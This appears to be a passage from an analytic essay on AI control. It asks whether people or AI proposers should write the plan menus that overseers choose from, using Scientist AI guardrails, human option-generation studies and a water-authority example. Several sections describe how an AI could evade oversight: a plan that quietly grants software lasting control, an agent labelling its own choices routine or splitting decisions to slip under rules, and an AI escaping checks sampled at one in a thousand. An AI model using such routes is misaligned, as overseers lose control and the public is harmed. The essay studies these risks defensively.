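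Bengio and colleagues illustrate the rule with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The published forecast influences the odds, so any forecast between 25% and 75% for a move up makes itself true. A Predictor could therefore push the number towards +10 while staying perfectly accurate. But if the Predictor is fully consequence-invariant, it must treat mirror-image futures alike, so any pull towards +10 comes with an equal pull towards −10. It could still steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

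A *scaffold* and a *guardrail* surround the Predictor. The scaffold is ordinary code that sends it questions and controls how the answers are used. The guardrail blocks any answer or action that, by the Predictor's estimate, would add too much to the risk of a specified harm. The limit applies to the increase in the log-odds of the harm, so a limit of 0.7 would allow a rise from 1% to just under 2%, or from 50% to about 67%.

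### What the safety bound covers

Training involves chance, so it could produce many different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues call one dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount compared with releasing nothing. They then group Predictors into bands with similar training loss and prove that, at every step $t$ of training,

$$P_t(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}$$

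$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when their settings are still random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. After training, the dangerous share in every band is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}$, and so is the average over all bands.

The bound has the same form as $n \cdot q(D)$, a starting rate times a limit on how much selection can increase it. The authority can count the items on a menu, but nobody can directly compute $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$. Bengio and colleagues argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because nothing in the training favours Predictors for causing harm, so any increase would have to come from an accidental correlation.

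For $R_{\text{shell}}$, they argue that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$. This is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But if one misunderstanding about mental health causes all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be as high as 1%, which weakens the argument. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't confirm it.

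The argument also depends on a prior and a dataset that nobody has manipulated, and on a guardrail that would be safe if the forecasts were ideal. That last condition must hold for everything the system releases over time, taken together, because answers that are acceptable individually can add up to a harm, as with the authority's spring and autumn plans. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by missing data. This matters for the metering plan, which might require only one such mistake, about a cancellation fee.

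Above all, the guarantee covers only the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agentic scaffolds out of scope, and they note that a scaffold may consult an untrusted agent, which can make the whole system an agent even if the Predictor is not. The plans would also come from the scaffold. Lu and Bengio describe a scaffold that receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, and a Predictor that then estimates their effects. In their example, the scaffold proposes a software patch and the Predictor estimates the chance that it will interrupt an essential service. Scientist AI would give the water authority forecasts and a safety check, but somebody would still have to write the eight plans.

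### How the metering plan could still reach the menu

Each method leaves the plan for lasting control a different way in:

| Method | What the training uses | Route for the metering plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Engineers' past plans | An ambitious plan in the training data, or a prompt for something exceptional |
| Approval | An overseer's ratings | A clause she misses, or ratings that follow forecasts or past results |
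| Scientist AI | A fixed dataset, for the Predictor only | Whatever writes plans in the scaffold |

Imitation keeps the risk low in this example if the requests stay ordinary, because nothing in the training makes the plan more common. Training on approval can make the risk lower or higher than imitation does, depending on the overseer. Suppose the metering plan gets the top rating whenever the official misses the clause about control. In the training loop described earlier, with menus of eight, the plan then becomes rarer if she misses the clause less than one time in eight, and more common if she misses it more often.

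With Scientist AI, the metering plan can reach the menu with an entirely honest forecast, and whether the guardrail blocks it depends on the harm people specified. Bengio and colleagues suggest several harms, including the AI system reducing people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. A guardrail built to prevent that harm might let the plan through, since the plan gives control to different software. Another of their examples, a concentration of resources or influence in a single actor, would fit the plan better if the authority set the threshold low enough to include a water utility's purchasing.

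A developer might also be tempted to use the Explainer as a planner by asking it what could explain five years of secure supply. Its answers would include plans that might have led to that result, so the question in effect selects plans for success. In the earlier example, one in ten working plans was dangerous.

The authority could combine the methods by letting an imitator write the plans and using the Predictor only to forecast their results. The imitator's plans would be no better than engineers' plans, and its developers could easily improve them by training it on the Predictor's forecasts. The Predictor's guarantee doesn't prevent this. The forecasts would still be honest, but the proposer would again learn to write whatever scores highest.

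## Menus written by people

Engineers could also write the menus themselves, so there would be no menu-writing model to train on forecasts. But engineers overlook good plans and write slowly. The slowness would hardly matter to a water authority that adopts one large plan a year, but it would matter to a company running thousands of AI agents.

### How many options people think of

*Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) reviews six years of experiments at the University of Oklahoma on what people do before they make a choice. In one, students suggested ways to relieve the university's parking shortage. They had unlimited time and could write down anything that came to mind. The researchers merged all the answers into one list and had people rate the usefulness of each idea.

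The typical student wrote about 11 ideas, and two or three of them scored above 45 on a scale where the best idea scored 100. The merged list contained 25 ideas that good. Only 7% of students thought of the best one:

| Idea | Rating | Students who thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the trolley and campus transit services | 100 | 7% |
| Build a high-rise car park | 77.5 | 63% |
| Add small-car spaces to student car parks | 60 | 7% |
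| Have employees park at the arena and take the trolley | 60 | 3% |
| Charge car-sharers less for parking permits | 55 | 10% |

The student newspaper was giving the high-rise car park a lot of publicity at the time, which probably explains its lead.

Paying students for ideas barely helped. In a second round, one group could earn up to $1 per idea depending on its quality, another earned $0.50 per idea, and a third earned no bonus. The group paid for quantity did somewhat better than the other two, but students still came up with only two or three good ideas. They also didn't realise how much they had missed. When asked how many good ideas remained, the groups gave median answers between 2.5 and 3. Gettys compares this to high blood pressure, which patients don't notice. Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987) later published a journal article on this work, *An evaluation of human act generation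 performance*.

Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, found a similar gap in decisions that mattered to the people making them. When the full set of options wasn't obvious, people identified fewer than half of them. On average, the options they missed were as good as the ones they found.

If engineers list eight of sixteen workable plans in this way, they have an even chance of missing the best one, but the loss may be small. If real chances of success vary as they did among the ordinary plans in the earlier river example, the best of eight plans has an average chance of 79.3%, and the best of sixteen has 80.3%. The best of a million would average 89.6% if the same bell curve held that far out and the predictor made no mistakes. So the authority loses far more by skipping the long search than by forgetting eight plans.

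Paul Nutt found in a 1998 study that firms often judge their strategic options by too few criteria, and that using more leads to better decisions (cited in Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008). Using too few criteria may also limit the options firms come up with. For example, engineers who think only about cost have little reason to propose a plan whose main advantage is protecting a river.

### Getting more options from people

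Siebert and Keeney's other four studies tested a remedy, prompting people with their own objectives. For example, someone might ask the engineers for a plan that protects the river, then for one that keeps bills low. Such prompts increased both the number and the quality of the options. But people also struggle to list their objectives. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* traces this to people considering too narrow a range of objectives and not thinking hard enough within that range. Giving people the names of categories helped, and so did challenging them to do better while warning them that important objectives were missing.

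Asking more people also helps. If each student has a 7% chance of thinking of the best parking idea, the chance that at least one student thinks of it is 52% with ten students and 89% with thirty. Thirty people writing 11 ideas each produce 330 drafts. If one in a million plans written by engineers is dangerous, as in the earlier examples, the chance that the list contains a dangerous plan is only about 0.03%.

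People who write a menu together should probably list options separately and then merge their lists. In another of Gettys's experiments, people guessed a student's main subject from the classes the student had taken. One person's list of guesses had a 34% chance of including the right subject. Four people working together raised this to 43%, but merging the lists of four people who had worked alone would have raised it to 54%. The task was to find explanations rather than options, but a committee writing a menu may well lose ideas in the same way.

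Some people also do much better than others. In Engelmann and Gettys (1983), *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, 12 graduate students in psychology suggested ways for their department to keep attracting good students. Each produced 26 distinct ideas on average, and the best of them covered nearly as much as the whole group's merged list. Expertise could have explained this, so the researchers also asked the same students how to help a penniless Canadian student find a way to live, a problem on which they had no special knowledge. The graduate students produced 213 ideas, compared with 127 from 12 undergraduates.

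The graduate students also scored nearly twice as high on a test that asks for unusual uses of common objects. Engelmann and Gettys therefore credit a general ability to produce varied ideas, although with 12 people in each group they could not determine how much expertise contributes. Earlier experiments had found that car mechanics and curriculum advisers were nearly as bad as non-experts at listing possible explanations in their own fields. An authority choosing people to write its menus might benefit from testing them for variety of ideas as well as knowledge of water engineering.

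### Human and AI research ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is one of the more careful comparisons between people and an AI proposer. More than 100 researchers who study language technology took part. Some wrote research ideas on set topics, and others rated those ideas alongside a language model's without knowing which were which. The raters judged the model's ideas more novel and slightly less feasible.

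In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the same team had 43 researchers carry out ideas assigned to them at random. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. This closed the earlier gap, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

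The model wrote about 4,000 short ideas for each topic, and the researchers' system removed duplicates and ranked the rest. The optimizer's curse would predict some disappointment after a search this large, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Both studies used ideas from a 2024 model, so they can't show how today's models would compare.

Only about 5% of those 4,000 ideas were distinct. Using several models may not help much. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. People repeat each other too, as the high-rise car park shows. But a menu of eight AI-written plans may be less varied than its length suggests, and a few plans from engineers could add more variety than another eight from the model.

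### Plans that people could not have written

The long search might also find plans that no group of engineers, however large, would think of. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sees such plans as the main obstacle to making AI safe by restricting its options. He calls them "superhuman strategies", meaning ways of seeking power that people could not have come up with, or could not recognise as harmful while an AI was carrying them out.

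A menu written by people excludes any plan that people could not have come up with. The people writing it don't need to know what those plans are, as they would if they had to block each one. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting and the other guarding it. The guard could think of any particular way to steal it, but there are too many ways to list and block them all. Someone writing a menu has an easier job because she lists only the actions she permits.

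Human authorship protects less against harmful plans that people can write but not recognise as harmful. An engineer could write the metering plan without noticing that it gives the software lasting control, though that should be rare.

The same exclusion also removes good plans that people could not have thought of, such as a cheap treatment process that no chemist has considered. As the proposer becomes more capable, the authority loses more by doing without it, but also avoids more harmful plans. Carlsmith thinks restricting options is most promising for AI systems that are not yet superintelligent. Some of these could be very useful without being able to take power from people who had taken precautions. The authority also loses less by using a human menu with such systems, because the AI's best plans are less far beyond the engineers' own.

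### When wider reach justifies delegating

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off mathematically. They ask when a person should hand a decision to an agent with different values. The answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its *reach*, the range of decisions and options available to it.

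In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Bob can reach two boxes that Alice can't. Whoever opens a box gets one of the listed payoffs, each equally likely. Both of them open a box if its average payoff is zero or more:

| Box | Possible payoffs | Average | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
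| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob |

Herrmann and colleagues score a decision-maker by

$$S = L - G$$

where $L$ is the expected loss from mistakes, including winning payoffs that the decision-maker turns down, and $G$ is the expected gain from winning payoffs they accept. Lower is better. Alice scores −0.11 on her three boxes and Bob scores −1.57 on his five, so she should let him decide.

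In money, Alice averages 0.67 per box and Bob averages 1.90. Bob's interests would differ from Alice's if, for example, he kept some of the money for himself, but she would still gain if he kept up to 1.23 each time. Herrmann and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which Bob tries to make Alice as badly off as possible. She should still delegate to him if his worst option is better than her best.

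They also warn that reach can make things much worse if it gives the agent access to very bad options. Suppose Bob can also reach a few boxes that are worth −1,000 to Alice, and he opens them because they benefit him. If more than about one box in 800 is like this, Alice would do better deciding for herself. Whether the authority should use an AI proposer likewise depends on how often the AI's additional plans include something like the metering plan, and on how good the other plans are.

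The argument for delegating is also weaker for a proposer meant to handle any problem. Herrmann and colleagues prove that someone should delegate every decision to an agent only if learning exactly what the agent believes and wants would lead them to agree with its preferences among the available actions. A proposer that only chooses pipe sizes could be useful with much less agreement. If its officials can recognise a bad plan, an authority that makes the final choice itself is safer than Alice, who hands over the whole decision.

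### Thirty thousand agents

The figures are very different for routine decisions. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were running at once on its main internal platform. Suppose that each agent faces one choice a minute and that a person can write six menus an hour. The number of people writing menus at any time would be

$$\frac{30{,}000 \text{ agents} \times 60 \text{ choices an hour}}{6 \text{ menus an hour}} = 300{,}000$$

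Staffing every hour of the week would take about 1.26 million employees working 40 hours each. The agents would also have to wait, so a task with sixty choices would take at least ten hours instead of one.

One choice a minute is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the precise rate. If agents chose once an hour, the company would still need 5,000 people writing at any time. But with agents choosing once a minute, 30 people would be enough if they wrote menus for only one choice in 10,000.

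Approving or rejecting what the agents propose would be quicker, but people tend to stop checking every step. Anthropic (2026), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, studied users of Claude Code, its AI agent for programming. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had not stopped paying attention. Interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise a programming agent whose mistakes are easy to reverse, but it suits a water contract less well, because an official may not notice a problem until after the authority has signed.

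### Human menus for the most important choices

A company could have people write the menus for important choices and let the agents write the rest. Having people write menus for randomly selected choices would achieve little. Carlsmith considers an AI that needs to take five bad actions to escape its developers' control while people check one action in a thousand. All five actions go unchecked 99.5% of the time. If people instead wrote the menus for one choice in a thousand, the AI would write all five menus it needed 99.5% of the time.

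The company therefore has to identify the important choices. If an agent does this, it can label a choice as routine and keep its own menu, so it influences who writes the menu as well as what is on it. Fixed rules avoid this. They might, for example, require people to write the menu whenever a choice would give software new access or commit the authority for more than a year.

An agent can stay within such rules by splitting a large decision into small ones. Twelve one-month contracts could have the same effect as a one-year contract. A limit on the total over time would help more than a limit on each choice.

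Important choices can also be urgent. If a pumping station fails at night, the authority may not have an hour to wait for an engineer to write a menu. Carlsmith points out that stopping an AI is not always a safe fallback, and gives the example of a military system in the middle of a war. The authority could have engineers write menus in advance for likely emergencies, but these wouldn't cover the unlikely ones.

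### Forms that a model fills in

Engineers can also write action templates with blanks for a model to fill in, such as "buy up to ___ litres a day from ___ for ___ days". A few dozen templates could cover thousands of daily choices, so this needs far fewer people than writing each menu by hand.

When a menu written by people has blanks for an AI to fill in, the AI is again proposing options. A contract with ten blanks and four permitted values for each has about a million versions, so a model that submits the version with the best forecast applies 20 bits of selection. With only two blanks, there are 16 versions, or 4 bits. A blank that accepts ordinary text could contain almost anything, including the metering plan.

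Engineers can limit the harm even when a model searches every version. If each contract expires after 30 days and includes a free right to cancel, no combination of prices and quantities gives the software permanent control through one contract. The engineers should check the blanks together, because a 60-day notice period that may be harmless in a one-year contract removes the right to cancel from a 30-day contract.

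### Editing and borrowing from AI drafts

People could instead edit plans that a model has written. This is much faster than writing plans from scratch, but editors remove only the problems they notice. In the earlier example of a model that searched a million drafts, about one place in eight on the menu held a dangerous plan. If engineers removed 90% of those plans, one place in 80 would still hold a dangerous plan, which is 12,500 times the rate in plans that engineers write themselves.

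Reading a draft may also affect what people come up with later. In an experiment that Gettys describes, people first explained one possible result of a decision, then kept returning to the factors in that explanation when they thought of other possible results. The experiment didn't involve AI drafts, but it suggests that engineers should write their own list before they read the model's.

A menu can also depend on AI without anyone planning it. An engineer might ask a chatbot for ideas, choose the best one and write it up under her own name. Suppose one option in a hundred reaches the menu this way, and the chatbot is as dangerous as the proposer that searched a million drafts. A menu of eight then has about a 1% chance of including a dangerous plan, nearly all of it due to the chatbot's ideas, compared with 8 in a million if engineers write everything themselves.

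An ordinary chatbot has not searched against the authority's predictor, so its suggestions should usually be much safer than those of a model that has. But an official who reads only the finished menu can't tell which model an engineer used. An engineer with access to the predictor could also search against it herself by revising a plan until its forecast improved. So the authority needs rules about how engineers prepare their plans, including which models they may consult and whether they can see forecasts before they submit. It would have to apply the same rules to its contractors, whose drafting it can't observe.

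### An AI that shortens a human list

People or fixed rules can also supply the options, with an AI removing some before a person chooses. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, where 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a computer game about fighting a forest fire. The forest was a grid of 100 squares, and at each step the player chose one burning square to put out.

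An AI trained on the game rated every burning square on a scale from 0 to 1. The system let the player choose only among squares whose ratings, after a small random boost, came within a set distance of the best one. A distance of 0 usually left the player just one square, while a distance of 1 allowed any burning square. Straitouri and colleagues tried many settings in between and found that a distance of about 0.1 worked best.

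At the best setting, players scored on average 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. The AI was already much better than people at this game, so most of the improvement came from it, but people still added something by choosing among the options it left. Straitouri and colleagues caution that they tested only one toy game.

This arrangement works well for the authority's safety problem because the AI can remove options but can't write them. Suppose engineers write 16 plans, a model cuts them to four, and an official picks one. If one in a million of the engineers' plans is dangerous, the final choice is dangerous at most 16 times in a million, even if the model keeps every dangerous plan and the official picks one whenever possible.

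The model can still steer the choice by removing good plans, just as a vendor can by leaving them off its menu. Officials could guard against this by reading the twelve plans the model removed and restoring any they liked. But Straitouri and colleagues tested a stricter system, in which players could never choose a square the AI had ruled out. Their experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain if players could overrule the AI.
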